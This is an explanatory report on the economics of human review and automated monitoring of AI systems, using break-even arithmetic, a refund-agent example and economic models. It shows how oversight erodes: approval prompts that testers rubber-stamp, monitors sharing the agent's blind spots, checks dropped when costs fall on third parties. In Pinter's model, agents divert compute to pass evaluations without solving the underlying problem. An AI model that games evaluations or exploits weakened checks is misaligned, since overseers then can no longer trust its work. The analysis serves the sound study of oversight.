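# Whether human review and monitoring of AI stay affordable as compute and labour prices change

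## What human review and monitoring cost, and when a check pays for itself

Many organisations now use AI systems to answer customers, read invoices, write software and make payments, and many also pay to have the results checked. The organisation that uses the system and pays for the checking is the deployer. There are two broad kinds of check. In human review, a person examines an output or action before or after it takes effect. An automated monitor is software, often a second AI model, that scores outputs or actions for signs of error or misuse. People still do much of the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agents (AI systems that work through a task in steps, using tools) in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

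A check is worth buying when it prevents more loss than it costs. The price of running the AI system is not directly part of that comparison, so checking doesn't necessarily become unaffordable because models tend to get cheaper to run while an hour of a reviewer's attention does not. The price of running the system does affect the comparison indirectly, in ways that take some care to separate.

### The layers

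In the strictest arrangement, the agent proposes an action and cannot take it until a person approves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, a second set of rules allows low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if wrong. Unlike review after the fact, prior approval can stop an irreversible mistake, but the agent has to wait for the person's decision.

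Under random sampling, a reviewer checks a randomly chosen share of outputs, usually after the fact. Reviewing 5% of outputs costs 5% as much as reviewing them all and finds, on average, at most 5% of the errors. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch errors, but it does provide an estimate of the error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong or harmful before any check). Deployers need this estimate to budget for the other layers.

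When people review only the outputs that a signal marks as doubtful, the share they review is called the escalation rate. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost per case as the agent's own cost plus the escalation rate times the cost of a review, so the signal's quality matters as much as the agent's. They ran 16 systems on 750 clinical-audit cases, using each system's stated confidence as the signal. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, assuming that reviewers settle nine in ten of the cases they receive.

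Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested document work of the kind that regulated financial firms do. When the tool stated no confidence, reviewers had no way to choose which outputs to check, so 100% needed review. Making the tool cite its sources and state a confidence cut that to 49%, with the remaining errors within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also re-read its own work took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, cut review only to 44%, and kept errors within the tolerance in 16 of 20 configurations.

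In automated monitoring, a machine scores all or nearly all traffic. Deployers often arrange it as a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a cascade to cut the extra computation for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%.

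### What goes into the bill

Reviewer time is usually the largest cost. Private employers in the United States paid $36.42 an hour for office and administrative staff in March 2026, benefits included, and $72.99 for professionals, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Review time per item varies far more than wages do. A clerk may check a form in three minutes, but experts took an average of 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages, to assess one model-made deliverable in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

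Delay is harder to see in the accounts. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model review as a queue and show that the average wait contains the factor ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of reviewers' capacity in use. This factor is 1 at half capacity, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so a team that looks efficient because it is busy can hold up the work waiting for review.

A false alarm is a sound output that a check flags or blocks. Someone has to spend time clearing it, and the customer or the agent may lose something in the meantime. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks in the American food-assistance programme, comparing ordinary checks targeted by risk alone with a mix of AI flags and ordinary checks. The risk-only approach cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the mix when a person needed 2.5 minutes per flag, and 4.2 times as much at ten minutes.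 Many of the flags may be false alarms, and the extra minutes spent on each one cut the mix's advantage by almost half, though it remained cheaper.

Monitors also use computation, and both monitors and auditors need records. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if a bank using agents to sign up clients logged every model call, reasoning step and tool use, keeping and processing the logs would become impractically expensive. They recommend recording less and watching high-stakes uses more closely. Setting up controls also takes time, and an analyst quoted in ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* says that adding them late can lengthen a project by months.

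### The break-even rule

Let p be the error rate, d the detection rate (the share of errors that the check catches), L the loss from one error that gets through, and c the full cost of checking one item, with delay, false alarms, computation and storage all in it. The check pays when

p × d × L > c.

The left-hand side is also the break-even cost, the highest price per item at which the check still saves more than it costs.

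The same idea appears in quality control. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a tipping point between no inspection and 100% inspection in 1986, based on comparing the cost of inspecting one item with the cost of letting a defective one through. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a version for AI that reads financial documents. If a field is correct with probability q, and a reviewed field is still wrong with probability r, review has the lower expected loss exactly when q < 1 − r − c/L. Substituting p for 1 − q and p(1 − d) for r gives the rule above. The advantage of the longer form is that r can include mistakes the reviewer adds by "correcting" fields that were right. It also shows that when r + c/L reaches 1, review does not lower the expected loss at any level of accuracy.

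Someone has to fix each error a check catches, so L should be the loss avoided minus the cost of the repair. For items that look alike, the rule is to check either all of them or none, because savings and costs both grow in proportion to the number checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives the same result for an agent's actions, then considers what happens if unreviewed errors feed into later actions and spread. Harm then grows faster than the number of unreviewed actions, and reviewing only a share can be best. In its example of a low-stakes agent, where harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of actions. If errors did not spread, the best policy would be to review none.

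### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer's AI agent decides refunds and gets 2% of them wrong. Each error costs the retailer $150. A reviewer catches 70% of errors and spends three minutes on each refund at $36 an hour, close to the American figure for office staff. Other costs are negligible. Review then costs $1.80 per refund and saves an average of 0.02 × 0.70 × $150 = $2.10, so it pays for itself with $0.30 left over.

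| Error rate | Loss counted per error | Saved per refund | Cost per refund | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $150 (retailer only) | $2.10 | $1.80 | Yes |
| 1% | $150 (retailer only) | $1.05 | $1.80 | No |
| 1% | $450 (retailer and third parties) | $3.15 | $1.80 | Yes, but not for the retailer |

Review only narrowly pays for itself. It would lose money if the error rate fell below about 1.7%, if the reviewer caught fewer than 60% of errors, if each refund took longer than three and a half minutes to review, or if the reviewer's hourly cost rose above $42. A reviewer at the professional rate would cost $3.65 per refund, which is more than the review would save the retailer.

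The last row of the table adds losses to people outside the firm, assumed to be $300 per error, as when a customer is wrongly refused and misses a rent payment. At a 1% error rate, the check now prevents $3.15 of loss for $1.80, so it is socially viable, meaning worth its cost when everyone's losses count. It is not privately viable, because the retailer pays the full $1.80 and recovers only $1.05. This may well be common. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes in a model of AI-assisted work that the cost of a missed defect falls on "someone, often someone else". Unless the retailer has to bear part of the $300, it has a sound business reason to drop a check that benefits society overall.

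### Where prices come in

If the agent's cost falls from $0.50 to $0.05 per refund, the check still saves $2.10 and costs $1.80, so it still pays for itself. But review rises from 78% of the combined cost of agent and reviewer to 97%. The share is even higher in the GDPval figures. An expert's own work on a task cost $361 on average, 474 times what GPT-5 cost. That puts the model at about 76 cents per task and the review at $86, or about 99% of the two together. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the cost of review and of the expert's time to redo failed work, the saving fell from a factor of 474 to 1.18.

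A manager who sees a line that takes up 97% of a budget will want to cut it, even though the share doesn't show whether the check pays for itself. The share also isn't typical of whole companies, since ITPro expects them to spend more of their AI budgets on tokens and licences than on governance. Prices affect the break-even point through factors other than this share.

**Wages.** These enter c directly. In the refund case a 17% rise in the reviewer's hourly cost is enough to turn the decision.

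**Volume.** The rule assumes that the retailer can hire any number of reviewers at $36 an hour. If a cheaper agent raises its refunds from 1,600 a day to 16,000, at three minutes each, it needs a hundred reviewers working eight hours instead of ten. If it keeps ten, each refund gets eighteen seconds. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) gives the general constraint that volume times review time per item must stay within reviewers' capacity, or some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. If that workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling capacity delays the overflow by only 2.6 years. Naito has not calibrated the model, and it concerns places such as patent offices, where anyone may submit. A retailer can at least hire in proportion to its sales. If it gives reviewers less time per item instead, their checks may get worse. Naito cites evidence that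 patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. Bartolucci and Vivo find that less thorough checking is the rational response to a long queue, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others.

As AI agents get cheaper, a retailer that skips human review can undercut one that keeps it by a larger percentage. At the same 1% error rate, counting both running costs and the retailer's expected losses, a refund handled by a $0.50 agent costs $2.75 with review and $2.00 without. With a $0.05 agent, it costs $2.30 with review and $1.55 without. The gap is 75 cents in both cases, but it rises from 27% of the reviewed cost to 33%. Neither retailer's price includes the $300 that falls on third parties.

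Cheap computation can make errors rarer. In GDPval's tests, two OpenAI models did better with more reasoning effort. Checking is worth less as the error rate, p, falls. In Lijo's example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find a defect and ten to repair it, while a missed defect means ten lost hours. Checking then takes more time than it saves if the error rate is below about 0.85%.

Stopping a check safely first takes many reviews to show that the rate is really that low. In Lijo's example, establishing this with 95% confidence takes 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect. For the refund agent, whose reviewer misses three errors in ten, the equivalent is 249 reviews in a row that find no error. An agent that truly errs in 1% of cases would manage such a run only about one time in six, so in practice the retailer needs a larger sample that tolerates a few errors. Stricter limits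 require far more cases. Showing that errors occur in fewer than one case in a thousand takes about 2,995 cases without an error, by the calculation in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, and more if the cases resemble one another, as invoices from a single supplier do.

**Cheaper substitutes for the reviewer.** The price of computation affects the cost of the check itself only when a monitor substitutes for the reviewer. If a monitor can do the reviewer's job for a few cents, c falls sharply, and checking may pay for itself at error rates too low to justify a human reviewer. A monitor that screens work before the reviewer sees it also leaves fewer errors to find, so the same $1.80 spent on human review catches fewer of them.

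### Dropped checks and empty ones

A check can fail economically in two ways. The deployer may drop it, or may keep it while it stops catching anything.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has examples of both. In its manual mode it asks the user to approve risky commands one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions drop this check by starting in a mode that skips the prompts. Where the prompts remain, users approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. To learn more, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. That share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty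 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells the product that contains the classifier, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a safeguard meant to stop such commands.

The break-even rule gives limited protection against reviews that catch few errors. In the refund example, with the error rate back at 2%, a three-minute review with a 13.6% detection rate costs $1.80 and saves only $0.41. But a reviewer who catches that little is probably not spending three minutes. Suppose the review is a five-second click, which costs $0.05. The click then nets the retailer $0.36 per refund, more than the $0.30 from careful review. If the $300 of outside loss is also counted, careful review is worth more, at $4.50 per refund compared with $1.17 for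 the click. A deployer that considers only its own losses can therefore have good reason to prefer the click, and it can still tell customers and regulators that a person approves every refund.

A check that no longer catches errors is harder to spot than one that has been dropped, because it stays in the process and its cost stays in the accounts. Even the reviewers may not notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. To find out whether a reviewer still catches anything, a deployer has to do roughly what Anthropic did and slip cases with known errors, called sentinel items, into the queue.

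## Economic models of whether human checking gets priced out

The break-even rule treats wages, error rates and the amount of work as fixed, but all three are likely to change as AI gets cheaper. Several economists have modelled what happens when they change together. Some expect firms to stop paying for human checks, while others expect the remaining human steps to become the most valuable part of the work. These predictions are often about different human steps, so they conflict less than they seem to.

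### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

The most detailed pessimistic case comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They treat the economy as a range of tasks and give each task two costs. The cost to automate it is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H is the task's complexity (roughly, how much one must measure to do it well), K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data. Doubling computing power halves this cost for every task. The cost to verify, meaning to have a human expert check the result, is

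c_H = w × t / S.

Here w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the feedback delay, the time until the outcome is known. The delay is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture investment. Experience shortens the effective delay because a seasoned expert can often predict the outcome. Most of the paper's pessimistic conclusions follow from the absence of computing power in this second formula.

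A firm automates a task when c_A is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to check the result when c_H is below its verification budget, B, the most it will pay for a check on that task. B functions like the break-even cost. The two conditions divide all tasks into four zones.

| | Check is within the budget | Check costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
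| A worker is cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues think AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code because users can check these in seconds. They expect trouble with longer and higher-stakes work.

Cheaper computing can move a task up the table, from the Human Artisan Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone or from the Pure Tacit Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone. It never moves a task sideways, so no task that people already check loses its check this way. That would take a higher c_H or a lower B. "Priced out" is therefore slightly misleading as a description of what cheap computing does in this model. Human attention disappears from a task when a machine replaces the person doing work that nobody could afford to check. Separately, Catalini and colleagues expect c_H to rise because automation removes the junior work in which future experts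 learn.

### Why a firm would leave the work unchecked

Suppose a specialist does a task for $100. An AI agent can also do it, and properly checking its work costs $60. If nobody checks the work, the agent's errors cost the firm an average of $30 per task and other people an average of $120. For simplicity, assume the specialist makes no errors and the check catches all of the agent's.

| Option | Cost to the firm, agent at $80 | Cost to the firm, agent at $5 | Cost to everyone, agent at $5 |
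|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist does the task | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Agent with a check | $140 | $65 | $65 |
| Agent without a check | $110 | $35 | $155 |

The firm keeps the specialist when the agent costs $80, but switches to unchecked automation once the agent costs less than $70. Whatever the agent costs, the firm doesn't buy the check, because it costs $60 and saves the firm only $30. When the agent costs $5, society would be best off with the checked agent, but the firm uses the unchecked agent, which is the worst of the three options for society.

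In Catalini and colleagues' version, the firm chooses its verification budget to minimise the sum of verification spending and the expected cost of failures. That expected cost is the volume of agent work multiplied by the share left unverified, the degree to which agents depart from what people intended, and the price the firm actually pays for the harm. As that price approaches zero, the firm loses its reason to verify and cuts the budget to the bare minimum. Firms also have an incentive to free-ride, because each pays the full cost of its own checking while the resulting tools and precedents make checking easier for everyone.

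Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gets a related result in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), using a model in which wages adjust. Firms hand computing capacity to agents that may divert some of it, for instance to passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. Diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy, and each firm takes that probability as given. Pinter then lets owners pay for verification that weakens the incentive to divert. More verification does not necessarily make people better off. If every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the reduction in diversion is lost. A small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare, but firms have to make it together, because a firm acting alone would give up capacity and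 barely change the shared risk.

### When experience costs more than it saves

Catalini and colleagues also describe a "verification cost disease". Experts work faster than novices but charge more. If the wage grows with experience, S, as S^ζ, the cost of checking one case is proportional to S^(ζ − 1), so it rises with experience whenever ζ is above 1. The table starts with a reviewer who earns $40 an hour and needs an hour per case.

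| Experience | Minutes per case | Cost per case, ζ = 0.8 | Cost per case, ζ = 1 | Cost per case, ζ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | 30 | $35 (wage $70) | $40 (wage $80) | $57 (wage $113) |
| 4 | 15 | $30 (wage $121) | $40 (wage $160) | $80 (wage $320) |

In the last column, a reviewer with four times the experience finishes in a quarter of the time and costs twice as much per case. A firm with a budget of $50 could afford only the novice. If frontier work needs the most experienced reviewers, it is the most likely to go unchecked.

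The formula has no detection rate, so the novice and the expert differ only in speed and pay, and there is no reason to hire the expert when the novice does the check for less. Suppose that ten cases in a hundred are wrong, and that the novice finds three of them while a reviewer with twice the experience finds seven. At ζ = 1.5, the novice costs $4,000 per hundred cases, or $1,333 per error found. The more experienced reviewer costs $5,657, or $808 per error found, so the more expensive check is better value. The cost disease matters only where the expert's pay rises by more than the combined gain in speed and errors caught.

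### A budget that moves, and a cost that computing can lower

The main model keeps the checking budget, B, fixed, but under the break-even rule B should fall when AI gets more accurate and rise when the stakes do. In a later section of the paper, Catalini and colleagues let the firm choose B, and the chosen budget rises with the number of agents deployed. Cheap AI therefore increases spending on checking in this version, because it leads to more agents. This result depends on the spending improving the checking of everything the firm runs, as a logging system or a set of tests would. A reviewer who reads one item at a time offers no such economy of scale, so growth in AI use makes it easier to justify shared tools but not item-by-item review.

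The model also treats checking as all or nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) lets the intensity of checking, s, vary from 0 to 1, and one of its example cost curves is s + s²/2. If the benefit of checking is proportional to s, the best intensity is 80% when the benefit is 1.8 per unit and 40% when it is 1.4. Below 1, the best choice is no checking. With a cost curve of this shape, a firm facing a falling benefit would reduce human review well before dropping it.

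Catalini and colleagues also include the feedback delay in the cost of checking, arguing that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. The refund reviewer spends three minutes on a claim, but a wrong decision may not come to light for weeks. Counting those weeks seems right for a venture investment but wrong for a refund or an invoice, where a careful reader can find the mistake on the page. Even a venture investor holds many investments at once, so the cost of waiting is closer to an insurance premium than to an hourly wage.

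Computing can also shorten the delay, because better logs, simulations and automated tests show sooner whether a result is right. Under the paper's formula, cutting the delay from a week to a day cuts the cost of verification by a factor of seven. Catalini and colleagues recommend such tools, and they name fields where checking is structurally cheaper than understanding, such as protein folding and mathematical proof. The cost of verification is independent of computing power only if computing has no effect on t or S.

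Catalini and colleagues include one other way for computing to affect the cost of checking, which is AI that checks AI. A check then costs the lower of the human price and a machine price that falls as computing grows. They think this creates false confidence, because an agent and a checker with similar architecture share blind spots, so the checker will tend to accept the agent's plausible mistakes. In the model, alignment decays in proportion to the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify, and AI checking multiplies the rate of decay by a correlation penalty. They assume, without estimating it, that this penalty is far above 1. Its size determines whether AI checking speeds up or slows down the decay, because AI checking also narrows the gap. If it really closed half of the gap, the penalty would have to exceed 2 for decay to speed up.

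Shared blind spots mean that a monitor catches few errors, but it can still be worth buying. Suppose a monitor for the refund agent, which has a 2% error rate, costs one cent per refund and catches only a tenth of the errors. It saves the retailer $0.30 per refund, for a net gain of $0.29, while careful human review nets $0.30. Even a retailer that knew the monitor's detection rate would find it almost as good a buy as the reviewer, and one that overestimated the rate would be more tempted to switch. Counting the $300 of outside loss from each error, the monitor is worth $0.89 per refund and the reviewer $4.50.

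### Baumol's cost disease

An older idea raises a similar worry without special assumptions about AI. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that some work hardly becomes more productive over time. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has still risen, because otherwise they would leave for better-paid jobs in industries where output per worker is growing. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, applies to any service that consists mostly of human attention.

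If nothing speeds up careful reading, it will become more expensive relative to work that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that in the United States, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. With a gap of 3 points, the ratio of machine to human productivity doubles in about 23 years.

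For the refund agent, suppose reviewers' pay rises 2% a year faster than prices. A three-minute review that costs $1.80 today would cost $2.19 in ten years. In the eighth year, its cost would exceed the $2.10 it saves. Greater accuracy could make review uneconomic much sooner than rising wages would, because halving the agent's error rate raises the ratio of cost to savings as much as doubling the cost of review, which would take 35 years at 2% a year.

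Cost disease also doesn't mean that people stop buying the service. An economy in which everything else gets cheaper can afford as many concerts as before, though they take up more of its spending. People can likewise keep paying for human review if the loss from an error grows with incomes. A customer whose time is worth more loses more from a wrongly refused refund, so the value of the check keeps pace with the reviewer's wage.

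Reviewers' wages may not rise, however. Cost disease raises wages only when other employers compete for the same people, and AI may be doing those other jobs. Catalini and colleagues summarise a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually performs every task that growth depends on. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skill, so a human reviewer would cost little more than a machine able to do the same review. Catalini and colleagues reply that unverified machine output only looks like growth, so people will still have to verify it. Whether cost disease raises reviewers' wages therefore depends on whether machines can do the reviewing, which is the point in dispute.

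### Why the last human step might gain value

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes David Autor, who concludes from this model that when automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

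Suppose a product is worth $100 only if all five of its steps succeed. A person does one step, and each step succeeds 90% of the time. Raising the human step's success rate to 95% adds $3.28 to the product's expected value. If machines then do the other four steps with 99% reliability, the same improvement adds $4.80, so better machines have made it worth almost 50% more.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a limit on the worker's time, which is spread over several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker gives more attention to the rest. Through this "focus mechanism", labour income can rise while automation is partial. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who is freed from routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. A refund reviewer might gain in the same way. If software gathers the order history, the reviewer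 can spend all three minutes judging the claim, and the detection rate may rise at the same cost of $1.80. Or the employer might keep the old detection rate and cut the review to two minutes. Gans raises the same possibility for lawyers, who may end up with less work and fewer jobs.

A more basic difficulty in applying the O-ring argument to review is that the human step in the example contributes something of its own, whereas a reviewer who only looks for machine errors has less to find as the machines improve. With four machine steps at 90%, about 34% of products contain a machine error, and a reviewer who catches 70% of these saves $24.07 per product. At 99%, only 3.9% contain one, and the reviewer saves $2.76. The same improvement raises the value of the human step by nearly half but cuts the value of the human check by almost nine-tenths. Many real jobs mix the two. Someone who decides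 what a customer's complaint is about performs a step, while someone who confirms that the agent applied the refund policy performs a check. O-ring models give good reason to expect the first kind of work to keep its value, but little reason to expect the same of the second.

Checks regain some value if cheap agents lead firms to run longer chains of automated steps. With a 1% error rate per step, about 39% of fifty-step chains contain an error. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain in which each step may introduce a new error or pass on an old one. If new errors appear at rate g and a check at each step catches a share ρ of the inherited ones, the share of corrupted outputs settles at g/(g + ρ − gρ). With 2% new errors and no checks, every output is eventually corrupted. A check that catches half of the inherited errors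 holds the share at 3.9%, and one that catches 90% lowers it to 2.2%, so most of the benefit comes from having any reasonable check. These checks use tokens (the units in which AI firms bill for model use), so cheaper computing makes them more affordable, which favours putting an automated monitor rather than a person at every step.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the payoff to automating one step depends on whether neighbouring steps can join the same block of AI work. A human check between two automated steps splits the block, so removing it may gain the firm more than the reviewer's wage. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may automate tasks in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. If that is right, human checks may survive several rounds of better AI and then disappear together.

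### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply a broader version of the O-ring argument to whole economies. In their model, all tasks are essential, and more of one task is a poor replacement for less of another. Even with unlimited output of most tasks, total output stays finite because the weakest links limit it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but that its user is not 100 million times more productive.

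Suppose an office can draft 100 documents a day and check 100. If we apply Jones and Tonetti's equation to review, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, finished output is 1/(1/drafts + 1/checks), or 50 documents a day. If AI raises drafting capacity tenfold, output rises only to 91. Doubling checking capacity would have added 17 documents a day before AI but now adds 76, so on these numbers the office should hire more reviewers.

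The result holds only if an unchecked draft doesn't count as finished. This is true where a client, a court or a compiler will reject unchecked work, but not for the retailer, whose refunds go out whether or not anyone has looked at them. Catalini and colleagues cite Jones and Tonetti with approval and call verification the ultimate weak link. They differ from the optimistic reading only on who notices when a check is missing. A firm has to pay for checking if a missing check stops the sale, but if the harm comes later or falls on someone else, checking can stay inadequate for years without costing the firm anything.

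Weak links also give firms a strong reason to automate the checking itself. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of the growth in American private-sector total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. A human reviewer who has become the bottleneck is therefore valuable only as long as no machine can do the job.

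How soon a machine can take over human checking depends partly on the cost of the last few points of accuracy. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) find that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so the cheapest arrangement often leaves the hardest part of a task to people. They fitted their model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision. A single firm would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. When many firms share one AI service and split its fixed costs, far more automation is worthwhile, and people typically keep only a small part of each automated task. This supports a lasting role for people in handling escalated cases.

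### More output, fewer errors each, more errors in all

Every comparison so far has been per item. Naito argues that in high-loss fields such as patent examination the total number of failures matters more, and that it rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If a deployer triples its output and halves its error rate, it makes 1.5 times as many errors. The number that get past review depends on how review changes as output grows. The table shows this for the refund agent, with ten reviewers who can each check 160 refunds a day and catch 70% of the errors they see.

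| | Before | Triple volume, ten reviewers | Triple volume, thirty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds per day | 1,600 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors made | 32 | 48 | 48 |
| Errors caught | 22.4 | 11.2 | 33.6 |
| Errors that get through | 9.6 | 36.8 | 14.4 |

The number of errors that get through rises by the same factor of 1.5 only if the retailer triples its staff. With the original ten reviewers, that number nearly quadruples, because two-thirds of refunds now go unread. The reviewers also catch half as many errors as before, so a manager who watches that figure would conclude that the agent has improved and the team has less to do. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which can fall while unobserved errors rise.

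Hiring the other twenty reviewers would cost the retailer $5,760 a day and save it $3,360. At a 1% error rate, even the original ten cost more than they save. The retailer therefore no longer has a financial reason of its own to pay for review, even though its total errors have gone up by half.

Whether this is a failure depends on whether one counts the rate of uncaught errors or their total number. With thirty reviewers, the chance that any given refund is wrong and uncaught falls from 0.6% to 0.3%, which a customer would call an improvement. With ten, it rises to about 0.8%. Naito holds that in high-loss fields people can tolerate only so many serious failures, however much work gets done. Jones's essay gives a reason to agree in some cases: weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since damage to one link can bring down everything that depends on it. An extra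 flaw in a payment system's software might do that, but an extra wrong refund does not.

### What the models cannot settle

The sign of almost every result above depends on a number that nobody in this literature has measured for checking. Catalini and colleagues have no data on whether reviewers' pay rises faster than their speed, or on how often an AI checker misses the same errors as the agent. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion of AI capacity. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to determine which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. Li and colleagues have data from a survey of 3,778 workers and experts and from their own experiments, but only on computer vision.

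The models also assume that firms know more than they do. A deployer can rationally drop a check only if it knows its error rate and its detection rate. The earlier sampling arithmetic shows how many cases it takes to learn the error rate, and the detection rate is even harder to learn. The refund example and the volume figures both assume a detection rate of 70%. At the 13.6% from Anthropic's test, the ten reviewers would not have paid for themselves even before the agent improved.

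## Economic models of reviewers' effort and skill as AI errors become rare

A reviewer's detection rate depends on effort, which the employer usually can't see, and on whether the reviewer still knows the work well enough to recognise a mistake. In several recent models, effort or skill depends on the quality of the AI. Most of these models find that good reviewing gets harder to sustain as errors become rarer, so the cost of a check can rise while its value falls.

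### The contracting paradox

*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, describes why it is expensive to motivate reviewers when AI errors are rare. If a deployer pays a reviewer for each finished item that turns out to be right, and the AI is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything unread is still paid for 99 items in 100. Careful reading can earn only the one remaining payment, so each payment has to be very large to make reading worthwhile. Cachon says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

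According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the research, a firm in this position may delay adopting the AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Any of these choices can be rational even when an attentive reviewer working with the better AI would produce the best results.

The idea that better AI can lead to worse results is somewhat older than Bastani and Cachon's work. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and co-authors in which improving the AI can hurt a firm if employees respond by putting in less effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, then tests it on professional recruiters. Bastani and Cachon ask how much a firm must pay to restore that effort.

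### What it costs to pay for accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at personal cost c(e), and corrects an AI error with probability q(e), so the finished item is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If pay rises linearly with the number of correct items and reviewers care only about average pay, sustaining a given level of effort requires expected pay of at least C/p, where the constant C depends on that level.

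A simple case shows where the 1/p comes from. Suppose the detection rate equals effort, so q(e) = e, and effort costs the reviewer e²/2. The deployer pays R for each correct item. The marginal benefit of effort to the reviewer is Rp, because effort raises the chance of a correct item at the rate p. The marginal cost is e, so the reviewer chooses e = Rp. To sustain an effort of 0.5, the deployer must pay R = 0.5/p per correct item.

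| AI error rate | Reward per correct item | Average pay per item | Average pay for approving everything unread | Loss per error above which the pay is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 | 999,500 |

The units are arbitrary, but the proportions are meaningful. Effort of 0.5 costs the reviewer 0.125 per item, and in every row the reviewer earns only 0.25 more by checking than by not checking. The rest of the pay rewards the reviewer for the AI's accuracy. The last column uses the break-even rule to show how large a loss would justify the check. Each time the error rate falls tenfold, that loss rises about a hundredfold, because the pay rises about tenfold and there are a tenth as many errors to catch.

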